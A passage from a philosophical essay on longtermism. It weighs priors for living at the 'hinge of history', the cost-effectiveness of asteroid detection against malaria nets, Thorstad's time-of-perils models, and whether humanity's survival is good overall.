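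| Prior probability | With a Bayes factor of 3 | With a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 7% | 72% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% |

### Ord's prior

The priors of 2.5% and 5% come from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* puts existential risk this century at about one in six. In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, Ord argues that a uniform prior is wrong because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out in one century, it cannot die out or lock in its values in a later one. Early centuries should therefore get a larger share of the probability.

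Suppose each century has the same chance of containing such an event, but we have no idea what that chance is. Laplace's *rule of succession* says that after *n* centuries without the event, the chance of it in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so this gives 1 in 2,002. Ord slightly prefers a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives 1/(2*n* + 2), or about 1 in 4,000. He then measures history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the coming century is about a twentieth of human history. The two rules then give about 5% and 2.5%.

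MacAskill objects that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she expected billions of people to follow her. The probabilities also don't add up to one. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives only a 75% chance that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be. The rule's answer also depends on whether we start counting at the origin of our species, farming or industry.

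Ord replies that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty when the total population is known, because one person's strength does not prevent a stronger person from living later. He thinks MacAskill's prior has a worse problem, since it makes extinction or permanent lock-in next century almost impossible based only on a hypothetical number of descendants, before anyone considers evidence about weapons or machines.

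Ord's prior, which comes from Laplace's rule, makes humanity's uneventful past unlikely. If we count in centuries, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that we would have got this far without a decisive event, and Ord admits that this reflects poorly on the prior. It also weakens the natural compromise of giving each prior some weight. If we put 90% on the uniform prior of 1 in 10,000 and 10% on Ord's 5%, the combined prior is about 0.5%, and evidence with a factor of 100 raises it to about 34%. But MacAskill points out that if we choose the weights before we take account of the uneventful past, that past should count against Ord's prior. Even if we count in lives, which makes the past only about twenty periods long, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 21 chance of no event so far. If the uniform prior makes an uneventful past nearly certain, Ord's share of the weight drops from 10% to about half a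 percent, and the final figure drops from 34% to about 3.5%. Ord accepts that this might lessen or even remove the effect of mixing the priors.

It is hard to say which prior is right. The uniform prior doesn't account for early events preventing later ones, and Ord's makes our survival so far surprising. Someone with imprecise credences could include both in her representor. After the same evidence, her credence that this century is decisive would then range from about 1% to 84%, so she would have no firm view about the hypothesis that was supposed to remove her cluelessness.

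### A short future and an early position

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the claim that the future will be astronomically large, so anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity was not about to die out and would have no reason to prevent extinction. Parfit called our time decisive because our survival is in doubt.

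Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. This makes a large difference to the prior. Suppose it is equally likely that one century remains and that a million remain. If only one remains, it is certain to be the most influential of those left, so the prior that ours is the most influential is slightly more than one half. This is the expected value of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries remaining, and not 1 divided by the expected value of *N*, which is about 1 in 500,000. Mogensen applies this to people. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, our chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000, which is far higher than one in a million trillion.

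However, nearly all of this probability comes from futures in which we are the last people. Someone who wants to save a long future also believes that, if we survive, we will have been among the most influential people in a very long history. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted this conditional claim, but the self-sampling assumption still makes it extremely improbable. Mogensen's correction shows that our time may well be the most important one left, but it does not remove the coincidence involved in successfully saving a long future.

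Some commenters on the 2019 post, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, argue that the coincidence is how early we live. If there will be a trillion trillion people, the chance that a random one of them is among the first hundred billion is one in ten trillion. Yet if humanity does have such a future, we are among the first, as we can tell by counting the people before us. Given that we live so early, it is not very surprising that we have unusual influence, because early people affect everyone who comes later and a small civilisation is easier to destroy. Those who reject the coincidence have to conclude that the future will be short, or that we are not really early and live in, say, a computer simulation of the distant past. This reply seems right. It means that we have to look at the actual dangers of early centuries and can't dismiss them with a prior, though it doesn't prove that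 our century is decisive.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on the prior. He claims that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge has grown, and that we should expect both trends to continue. He concludes that the most influential people are probably still to come.

MacAskill compares us with an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew spontaneously in piles of straw. That person knew of hardly any existential risks and could have done nothing about an asteroid. He also thought slavery natural and judicial torture proper, so his idea of a better world might horrify us. The argument is weaker for 1970, but scientists had not yet described nuclear winter, and philosophers had barely begun to study the value of creating additional people. MacAskill says we still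 don't know, among other things, how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value, and how good or bad it would be for civilisation to continue.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on the 2019 post, thinks MacAskill underrates earlier people. Alan Turing and other founders of computer science discussed the dangers of intelligent machines, and scientists worried about germ warfare early in the twentieth century. Early work can also be worth more because nobody else is doing it, so someone who founds a field of research may do far more good than someone who later makes it 1% larger.

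Mogensen raises a further problem about whose probabilities we should use to calculate expected good. MacAskill says that we should use our own. But by our probabilities, a person in 1600 could have done a great deal of expected good. His ignorance made him unlikely to choose the right act, but it did not change what that act would have achieved. Mogensen considers a repair, on which a person's influence is the expected good, by our probabilities, of whatever he would have chosen if he had tried to do the most good. This works for the comparison with 1600, since we know more than people did then. But when we apply it to ourselves, there is nobody better informed to judge our choices.

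MacAskill also leaves the line between direct spending and investment unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, while shaping a society's values seems to count as direct spending. Even if the good we can do directly is rising, the good we can do by investing may be rising just as quickly, in which case the trend gives us no reason to wait. Finally, the argument implies that we are more influential than anyone before us. Mogensen notes that, with 100 billion people in the past, the self-sampling assumption gives us at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential so far. MacAskill accepts that we are more influential than our predecessors because of ordinary historical evidence, so he can hardly claim that such evidence is always too weak to overcome a low prior.

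### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill himself offers two reasons to think the present is unusual. If humanity spreads to other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will live in a civilisation with many planets. We live on just one, where a single disaster can reach everybody and a given sum of money is an unusually large share of the world's wealth. We can also talk to almost anyone immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years and one across the galaxy would take 100,000.

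He thinks this should raise our probability considerably, but he sees limits. Living on several planets would protect us from an asteroid, but much less from a hostile superintelligence or a permanent global dictatorship. We may also stay on Earth for thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread over the solar system could exchange messages within hours. So the whole period before we reach the stars is unusual, and this century is a small part of it.

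He regards fast economic growth as the strongest argument for the hypothesis. The world economy has recently grown at about 3.5% a year. If it grew at only 2% for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, which nobody thinks possible. So growth must slow down, and we live in a brief period of very rapid change. This makes us more likely than people in slower times to discover whichever technologies decide the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the same 10,000-year period as us. But the argument doesn't favour this century over the next few.

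If we only want to know when to act, we need to compare our time only with the times we could save resources for, perhaps the next thousand years. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a forum post about MacAskill's chapter, points out that the low prior then matters much less. If one twenty-year period in the next thousand years will be especially good for spending, the prior chance that we are in it is 1 in 50. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 raises this to about 6%, and a factor of 100 raises it to about 67%.

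Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, defends a claim close to Parfit's in his series *The Most Important Century*. He argues that AI could automate scientific research this century, which would speed up progress enormously and might soon lead to a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. He responds to the charge of self-importance by arguing that every view about our place in history is strange. Even if humanity took another 100,000 years to reach the stars, we would be living in the first tiny fraction of a history billions of years long. Like the point about our early position, this argument makes the hypothesis less suspicious, but the case for this particular century still rests on the predictions about AI.

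### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill has since changed his mind, at least partly. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he contrasts two ways of predicting the future. His earlier argument took the *outside view*, on which we should expect long-standing trends to continue and doubt that our own time is special. People who take the *inside view* try to understand what drives events. Early in 2020, for example, they took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously and foresaw that it would disrupt ordinary life. MacAskill thinks a particular group of inside-view thinkers has been right more often about the pandemic, solar power and progress in AI.

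He also singles out the near future because companies are increasing their investment in AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which they can do only once. He therefore expects unusually rapid progress over five to ten years and calls these years "a special time". He admits that he compared the two kinds of prediction only informally, and that many of the best professional forecasters do not share his views.

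This evidence deserves some weight, and MacAskill's change of view partly addresses his complaint that people are unreliable judges of historical importance. However, the successful predictions were about how quickly something would grow or spread, not whether an attempt to improve the long-run future would succeed. In the same interview, MacAskill considers a society of humans and trillions of AI beings and says, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

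### Stakes without direction

That remark shows that we can know a time is important and still know little about what to do in it. Even if we were certain that events this century will settle humanity's future, we would know only that *V* in the formula Δ*p* × *V* + *S* is very large in magnitude, but could be positive or negative. We would still have to find out whether the outcome we aim at is better and whether our act makes it more likely.

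John Adams, for example, thought that American institutions would last for thousands of years and that it was vital for them to begin well. A delegate to the Constitutional Convention in 1787 who agreed with him would still have had to decide whether a union that protected slavery was better than no union at all. Adams's view would have given the delegate a reason to think hard about the question, but no reason to favor either answer.

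MacAskill's definition might seem to close this gap, because it counts a time as influential only if people can do a lot of expected good in it. In Wiblin and Harris's 2020 interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, Wiblin imagines a century in which a random number generator will determine the future and nobody can stop it. MacAskill agrees that such a century would not be influential in his sense, and adds that the same would be true if people could change the future but didn't know how.

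So if our century is influential in this sense, someone alive now can do a great deal of expected good. But we cannot use this to show that we are not clueless, because we would first have to compare the expected good of different acts, and whether we can do that is what is in dispute. MacAskill's example of the 60% and 80% chances assumes that we have exact probabilities of choosing rightly and that a wrong choice does no harm. Suppose that a right choice does 1 unit of good, a wrong choice does 1 unit of harm, and our chance of choosing rightly lies anywhere between 40% and 70%. The expected value of acting then ranges from −0.2 to +0.4.

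A donor with imprecise credences could be certain that this century is influential and still not know what to do. Suppose two probability functions together represent her credences, and she can choose between two acts or do nothing.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | +100 | −80 |
| Act B | −80 | +100 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

On each function, the best available act does 100 units of expected good. If the best act in any other century would do only 10, this century is the most influential on both functions. But each function's best act is no better than doing nothing on the other function, so under maximality she prefers neither act to doing nothing. We could define influence more strictly, so that the same act must do a lot of good on every function, but then we would have to find such an act before we could call the century influential.

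The view that we live in a time of perils supports action only if people can lower the risk, and the evidence that they can has to come from particular dangers and remedies. General facts about our place in history, such as fast growth or life on a single planet, are not evidence of whether a given remedy reduces or increases the danger.

A decisive time could still reduce cluelessness by shortening the period we have to forecast. If some event within thirty years will permanently settle who holds power, a donor needs to trace her gift's effects on that outcome only as far as the event, not through the thousand years of politics that would otherwise have followed. This is an advantage over malaria nets, whose effects on population and growth have no such end point. But MacAskill points out that reliable long-term planning is harder when technology is changing fast, so the thirty years before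 such an event may be harder to predict than thirty ordinary years. The donor would also still have to know which outcome would be better.

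## Defending against asteroids

We can measure the danger from asteroids better than we can measure most other threats to human survival. Asteroids follow known physical laws, so astronomers who have observed one for long enough can calculate whether it will hit Earth decades from now. Engineers have also tested a way to deflect them on a real asteroid. If we can tell whether any attempt to lower existential risk makes the long-run future better, we should be able to tell for asteroid defense.

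### What astronomers have found

By September 2026 astronomers knew of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids, according to Fraza's Ukrainian news report *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів* (2026). The European Space Agency (ESA) risk list then contained 2,023 with some chance of hitting Earth. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* describes most such objects as very small, with chances of impact typically much lower than 1%.

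An asteroid more than a kilometre wide would have effects all over the world. Astronomers have found over 880 of an estimated 934 of these, according to the Bulgarian article *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*. Asteroids at least 140 metres wide can destroy a city. NASA's acting planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, says in Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026) that about 15,000 of them, or 60%, are still missing from the catalogue. NASA plans to launch an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, in September 2027 to look for them. It asked for $174.2 million for the project in its 2023 budget and received $39.9 million, which delayed the work.

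These mid-sized asteroids are a good reason to build telescopes, but none of them could kill everyone. The argument from extinction is about much rarer objects, at least 10 kilometres wide. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites Ord's estimate that the remaining chance of one hitting Earth in the next hundred years is 1 in 150 million.

In September 2022, NASA's DART mission crashed a half-tonne spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, to test deflection. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by 32 minutes. ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) describes this as the first demonstration that people can redirect an asteroid. But an asteroid 10 kilometres wide would have about 240,000 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density. Nancy Chabot, who led DART, says in Exame that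 nobody has a system ready to deflect even a smaller one.

### Greaves and MacAskill's estimate

Greaves and MacAskill use asteroids to show that some spending does far more for the distant future than malaria nets do for people alive now. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Across more than 99% of the sky, it had tracked every one at least 10 kilometres wide. Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's estimate that finding the remaining large ones would cost at most another $1.2 billion.

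A catalogue saves lives only if people act on it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by a 10-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this by a twentieth. People who had the warning could try to deflect the asteroid, or they could build bunkers and store food. Completing the search therefore lowers extinction risk by

1/150,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/20,

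which is one in 300 billion.

The benefit per dollar depends on how many people we expect to live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The table gives the expected number of additional lives per $100 spent. For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives.

| Expected future lives | Spaceguard up to 2012 | Completing the search |
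|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 500 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 500 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.05 | 0.00003 |

On the restricted estimate, Spaceguard did twice as well as nets, but completing the search would do about 800 times worse than nets. It would break even with them if there were roughly 10¹⁷ future lives. Benefits to people alive today can't make up the difference. With a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid kills all 8 billion of them, even a perfect defence would save only 53 lives in expectation, while the same $1.2 billion spent on nets would save about 300,000.

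The percentages for extinction and for the value of a warning are also guesses, since nobody has watched a civilisation live through such an impact. But an error of a factor of ten in either direction would change the size of the benefit, not its sign. In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry offers asteroid detection as a counterexample to the view that we can't predictably improve the long-term future. Detection does work towards its goal much more simply than a donation that works through fertility, growth and politics. But we still have to check that asteroid defence can't create the danger it is supposed to remove.

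### Turning an asteroid towards Earth

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro objected in the 1990s that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. Many more asteroids narrowly miss Earth than hit it, and a machine that can deflect the ones that would hit could also push some of the others into Earth. A circle with ten times Earth's radius has a hundred times the area of Earth's cross-section, so if we ignore Earth's gravity, about a hundred asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of its centre for each one that hits.

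A perfect system for deflecting 10-kilometre asteroids would remove a 1 in 150 million chance of impact per century, but it would make us less safe if the chance of somebody using it to cause such an impact were higher than that. It is hard to be that confident that no government or company would misuse it in a hundred years. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord, who takes the danger from asteroids seriously, opposes research into deflection for this reason. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the technology too, and Thorstad thinks they would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

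One answer is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. The attacker might have to wait years for it to arrive, astronomers in other countries could see it coming, and a large one would kill the attacker's own people. A state that wants to threaten its enemies already has better options. These drawbacks make deliberate use by a government unlikely, but they don't prevent accidents or deter people who want to kill everyone.

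It is better to treat the search for asteroids separately from the means of deflecting them. Telescopes, bunkers and food stores can't move an asteroid, so they don't add to the danger that someone will misuse a deflection system. Governments can wait to build such a system until astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course. Waiting gives up some protection, because a comet from the outer solar system might arrive with too little warning for engineers to build anything. Even so, a donor who thinks misuse is more likely than a natural impact can fund telescopes and food stores but not deflection.

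The spending could still have other side effects. The search might, for example, train engineers who go on to build weapons, or it might encourage governments to cooperate against other dangers. In Mogensen's comparison, a rise in extinction risk of two in 10¹⁶ was enough to outweigh the lives saved by a $7,500 gift to malaria nets, and we could not rule out a rise that large. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $7,500 spent on completing the search lowers extinction risk by only two in 10¹⁷, so a rise a tenth as large would cancel the benefit.

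Spaceguard was much less exposed to this problem, because each $7,500 spent on it lowered the risk by about four in 10¹⁴. It had the advantage of starting before astronomers had found most of the large asteroids. The direct effect of completing the search is easy to understand, but is now so small that we can't be sure it exceeds the side effects. A larger future does not help, because it increases the importance of both effects equally.

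### What surviving this century is worth

Greaves and MacAskill multiply a change in extinction risk by an expected number of future lives. That number depends on how long humanity would last after surviving an asteroid, which in turn depends on every other danger it faces. Thorstad examines this dependence with a simple model from Ord. In this model, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction.

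If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* for this century, an expected (1 − *r*)*v* for the next, (1 − *r*)²*v* for the one after that, and so on. These add up to *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth only five centuries of human life.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

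*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the starting level of risk cancels out. Even removing the risk completely gains no more than *v*, the value of one century of human life.

For asteroids it is more natural to consider an absolute cut in risk, since the number of large asteroids doesn't depend on how dangerous our weapons are. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million gains a millionth of *v*/*r*, which is 0.000005*v* at a constant risk of 20% and 0.0005*v* at 0.2%. The more dangerous we think the world is, the less stopping an asteroid is worth, because something else will probably kill us soon afterwards. This is the opposite of what many people expect, and it counts against treating high risk by itself as a reason to work on survival.

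Thorstad tries several ways to make the gain larger. Later centuries might be more valuable because more people are alive or their lives are better. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from us, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v*, compared with 0.1*v* in the simple model. At a risk of 0.2%, the same proportional cut gains almost 50,000*v*. We might also cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, but if the risk starts at 20%, that gains only five ninths of *v*.

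### If the danger passes

The gain is much larger if we live in a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but drops to 0.01% in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v* instead of 5*v*, so cutting this century's risk by one in a million in absolute terms gains 0.01*v*. This is 2,000 times the gain if the risk stays at 20%.

However, the danger may last longer than a century. Suppose there are *N* dangerous centuries, including this one, and the risk in each later century is *s*. Cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* gains

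*d* × [*v*(1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*].

The first term in the brackets is the value we can expect during the dangerous period. The second is the value of the safe period multiplied by the chance that, having survived this century, we also survive the rest of the dangerous ones. With *r* at 20% and *s* at 0.01%, an absolute cut of one in a million has these values:

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Gain |
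|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01*v* |
| 2 | 0.008*v* |
| 5 | 0.004*v* |
| 10 | 0.001*v* |
| 20 | 0.00015*v* |
| 50 | 0.000005*v* |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, we might as well assume that it never ends. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

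The later risk also has to be very low. If it drops only to 1% per century, surviving a single dangerous century is worth 100*v*, and reducing that century's risk by one in a million gains 0.0001*v*. Even small risks add up over long periods. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* notes that a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years leaves only about a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years.

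We can use the model to see what Greaves and MacAskill's estimates require. They estimate that about 10¹⁰ people could live on Earth in a century. If *v* is 10¹⁰ and the risk drops to 0.01% next century, humanity can expect 10,000 more centuries and 10¹⁴ more lives. This is their restricted estimate, on which nets do far better than completing the search. If the risk stays at 20%, we can expect only 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. To reach their main estimate of 10²⁴, we could suppose that humanity settles the solar system, with 10¹⁹ lives per century, and lasts for an expected 100,000 centuries. So the search beats nets only if the danger passes and humanity then becomes much larger.

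### Will the danger pass?

The prior probability of living at such a decisive time is low, and Thorstad also doubts that we have good reasons to expect a lasting drop in risk. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by their own reasoning we should expect the risk to rise. To expect it to fall instead, they need some reason to think we will soon learn to control it.

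Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain why it would, or how this would achieve the two-thousandfold reduction in risk required, from 20% to 0.01%. He takes unity as an example. Countries may underinvest in safety because each cares mostly about its own citizens. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so twenty times the reason to act. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Twenty times the motive could reduce risk more than twentyfold if safety turned out to be cheap, but we have no particular reason to expect that.

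Another argument comes from economics. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose if they die. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, they therefore move more and more workers and scientists into safety, and the risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils. But the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction are more afraid of technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. And Aschenbrenner proves his results for a society that allocates its resources optimally, while real governments have reason to leave the cost of protecting everyone to other countries.

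Settling other planets, which some people expect to make us safe, would help much more against asteroids than against a hostile AI, as MacAskill notes. Asteroids are a small part of the danger. Ord puts the risk of extinction from all natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, and total existential risk at one in six. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they will take thousands of years to build, so the dangerous period would still be long.

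Thorstad deliberately leaves out the important argument that AI could itself end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, points out that humanity may face the danger from superintelligence only once, when it arrives, so we shouldn't count the same risk again in every later century. If we survive, a benevolent superintelligence might then protect us from the other dangers. This is a fair criticism of a model with constant risk, but it holds only if the protection is permanent and nearly complete.

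The time of perils hypothesis can also make a difference even if it is unlikely. Suppose we give a 10% probability to the version in which the risk drops to 0.01% next century, and 90% to a constant risk of 20%. The expected gain from cutting the risk by one in a million is then about 0.001*v*, which is 200 times the gain at a constant risk. To keep the gain close to Thorstad's lower figure, we would have to put the probability of this version well below 1 in 2,000. His arguments seem strong enough to make us doubt the hypothesis, but not to justify a probability that low.

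Someone with imprecise credences might allow any probability from zero to 10%. Her expected gain would then range from 0.000005*v* to 0.001*v*, which is a factor of 200, but it would always be positive. Thorstad's argument therefore affects how much survival is worth and how easily side effects could outweigh it. It can't show that survival is bad, because his model assumes that every century of human life has positive value. If *v* is negative, every gain in the table becomes a loss.

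### Is survival better than extinction?

Most people find it obvious that *v* is positive. Life expectancy has risen, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and many people care about a wider circle of beings than their ancestors did. Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, questions whether we can project these trends over thousands or millions of years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts were little better than chance beyond about five years, and few demographers forecast populations beyond the next century or so. Kruus also cites Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it.

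Kruus distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. In *strong axiological cluelessness*, we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. He applies the principle of indifference here, which makes every utopia as probable as a corresponding dystopia, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. In *weak axiological cluelessness*, we know a little, but we should allow for our uncertainty when we make decisions.

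Kruus works out the consequences for biological risks, using a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on healthcare systems around the world to reduce the risk of an extinction-level biological catastrophe this century by 1%. The cost of saving a year of life is $250 billion divided by the product of the expected number of catastrophes, the years of life lost in each, and the 1% reduction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 10¹⁶ years lost, nearly all of them in the future. If the long-term future has an expected value of zero, only people alive now count, and the loss is 4 × 10¹¹ years. Kruus compares the results with GiveWell's best charities, which save a year of life for about $100.

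| Catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | Kruus's cost if the future is worth zero | Cost from his formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125–$5 | $32–$126 | $3,100–$12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–$50 | $4,509–$12,626 | $450,000–$1.25 million |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–$1,600 | $7,891–$394,571 | $780,000–$39 million |

Kruus's published costs are about a hundred times lower than his inputs imply, apparently because he left out the 1% reduction when he recalculated them. On his published figures, reducing biological risk does better than the best charities on only one of the six estimates. With the reduction included, it does worse on all six, which strengthens his conclusion.

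The mistake matters more for his other main result. Kruus calculates that if we are only weakly clueless, a 50.1% chance that the future is good is enough for biological risk reduction to beat the best charities on four of the six estimates, and he concludes that the case for it is quite robust. But if the 10¹⁶ years of life are either all good or all bad, a 50.1% chance that they are good gives an expected value of 0.2% of 10¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹³ good years. At that value, the charities beat risk reduction on five of the six estimates. Risk reduction needs about a 66% chance of a good future to beat the charities on four.

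If the future is much larger, a probability barely above one half would be enough to make preventing extinction enormously valuable, as Kruus says. But if 50.1% is enough, 49.9% makes preventing extinction enormously harmful. The case for preventing it would be robust only if we could be sure which side of one half the probability was on, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points is far smaller than our uncertainty about the distant future.

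Strong axiological cluelessness doesn't seem to describe our situation well either, because our evidence isn't symmetrical. People usually try to make their own lives go well, and hardly anybody aims at misery for its own sake, but people have often caused vast suffering while pursuing something else. We have no agreed way to weigh these different kinds of reasons, so the case looks more like Greaves's complex cluelessness. If our credence that the future will be good ranges from 45% to 60%, the expected value of 10¹⁶ years of life ranges from −10¹⁵ to +2 × 10¹⁵.

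### Animals and digital minds

We can be more confident that most human lives are worth living than that the future as a whole will be good, because humans may be a small minority of the beings in it. Many philosophers think that most farmed animals have lives worse than nothing. If they are right, humanity's survival could be bad overall for as long as we keep farming them.

The effect on wild animals may instead favour preventing our extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* suggests that the average welfare of animals is probably negative, and that people plausibly improve total welfare by reducing the number of wild animals. On this view, our extinction would leave more animals to suffer. The cause of extinction also matters, since an asteroid would kill a great many animals along with us, while a human disease might leave most of them alive. *An Evolutionary Argument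 undermining Longtermist thinking?* lists some questions we have to answer by judgement, including which animals matter morally and whether people will ever stop farming animals that have miserable lives.

Digital minds could outnumber all of these. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10³⁶ lives if biological humans settle the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if digital life is possible. We have no experience of what digital lives would be like. The minds' owners might give them constant pleasure at almost no cost, or might copy a suffering mind a billion times because it did its job well.

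If the future consists of ordinary human lives on Earth, we have fairly good reason to think most of them will be worth living, but there are too few of them for completing the asteroid search to do more good than bed nets. There are more than enough lives if we include settlements across the galaxy and digital minds, but we know far less about whether those lives would be good.

A donor who cares more about preventing suffering than creating happiness will find survival harder to defend. Suppose the future contains nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering. The total is positive if units of each count equally, but negative if suffering counts more than nine times as much. More evidence about the future wouldn't settle how much suffering should count, since people could agree on every fact and still weigh it differently.

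### Who would replace us

Parfit thought that we are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. If he was wrong and we went extinct, another civilisation might eventually settle the stars our descendants would have reached. Our survival would then add only the difference between what we would do with those stars and what that civilisation would do, and we know nothing about its values. If it would treat digital minds better than we would, human expansion to those stars could make things worse there.

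Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us. Greaves and MacAskill say that the chance of humanity re-evolving is minuscule, but a successor wouldn't have to be human. An asteroid killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years, which is time for about fifteen more intervals of that length. If there is a 30% chance that a successor would build a civilisation as good and as long-lived as ours, the expected loss from our extinction is 30% smaller. Preventing extinction is then less valuable, but its value is still positive unless we expect the successor to do considerably better than us. An AI catastrophe would be different, because the AI systems might take our place immediately.

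### Keeping our options open

One argument for survival is meant to work even if we can't tell whether the future will be good. If humanity survives, later people can investigate that question with better knowledge and decide whether to continue. Extinction is irreversible, so we should keep that option open.

Suppose the future has probability *p* of being good, and that a good future is worth 1 unit and a bad one −1. Suppose also that if the future is going badly, there is a probability *q* that people will notice and stop it before it does much harm. The expected value of survival is then *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If *p* is 0.4 and nobody would ever stop a bad future, survival is worth −0.2. If people would stop half of the bad futures, it is worth +0.1. In that second case, a donor whose credence in a good future ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 has a firm reason to favour survival, because its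 expected value is positive across the whole range.

But people are least likely to use the option in the futures where it matters most. If a future is full of suffering, those in power probably don't know about the suffering, don't care about it, or benefit from it. The victims may be animals or digital minds with no say in the decision. A lock-in could also prevent anyone from changing course, and a civilisation spread over many stars might be unable to make decisions together. With *p* at 0.4, survival has a positive expected value only if *q* is above one third, and we have no good evidence that it is.

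People who study the question further could also reach the wrong answer, and end a good future or spread a bad one. The option still has value, because an asteroid impact would end the investigation, whereas survivors might learn something we have missed. A donor could also try to improve survivors' decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many interventions can influence the long-term future without reducing existential risk, and that focusing only on that risk can lead to harmful decisions. But whether she pays for telescopes or for better institutions, she is relying on a view about how powerful people will treat the weak in the distant future, which is much of what she was unsure about when she asked whether survival is good.

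## Believing that AI catastrophe is near

Many well-informed people think AI could kill us or take control of the world within a few years. A donor who agrees may feel that she no longer needs to worry about the distant future. If machines will probably take over around 2030, it seems pointless to ask how malaria nets will affect the year 3000.

She could mean that there is little future left to worry about, that the whole future depends on one event we can already foresee, or that saving people alive today is reason enough to act. Each claim needs its own defence and depends on how likely and how near the catastrophe is.

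### When transformative AI might arrive

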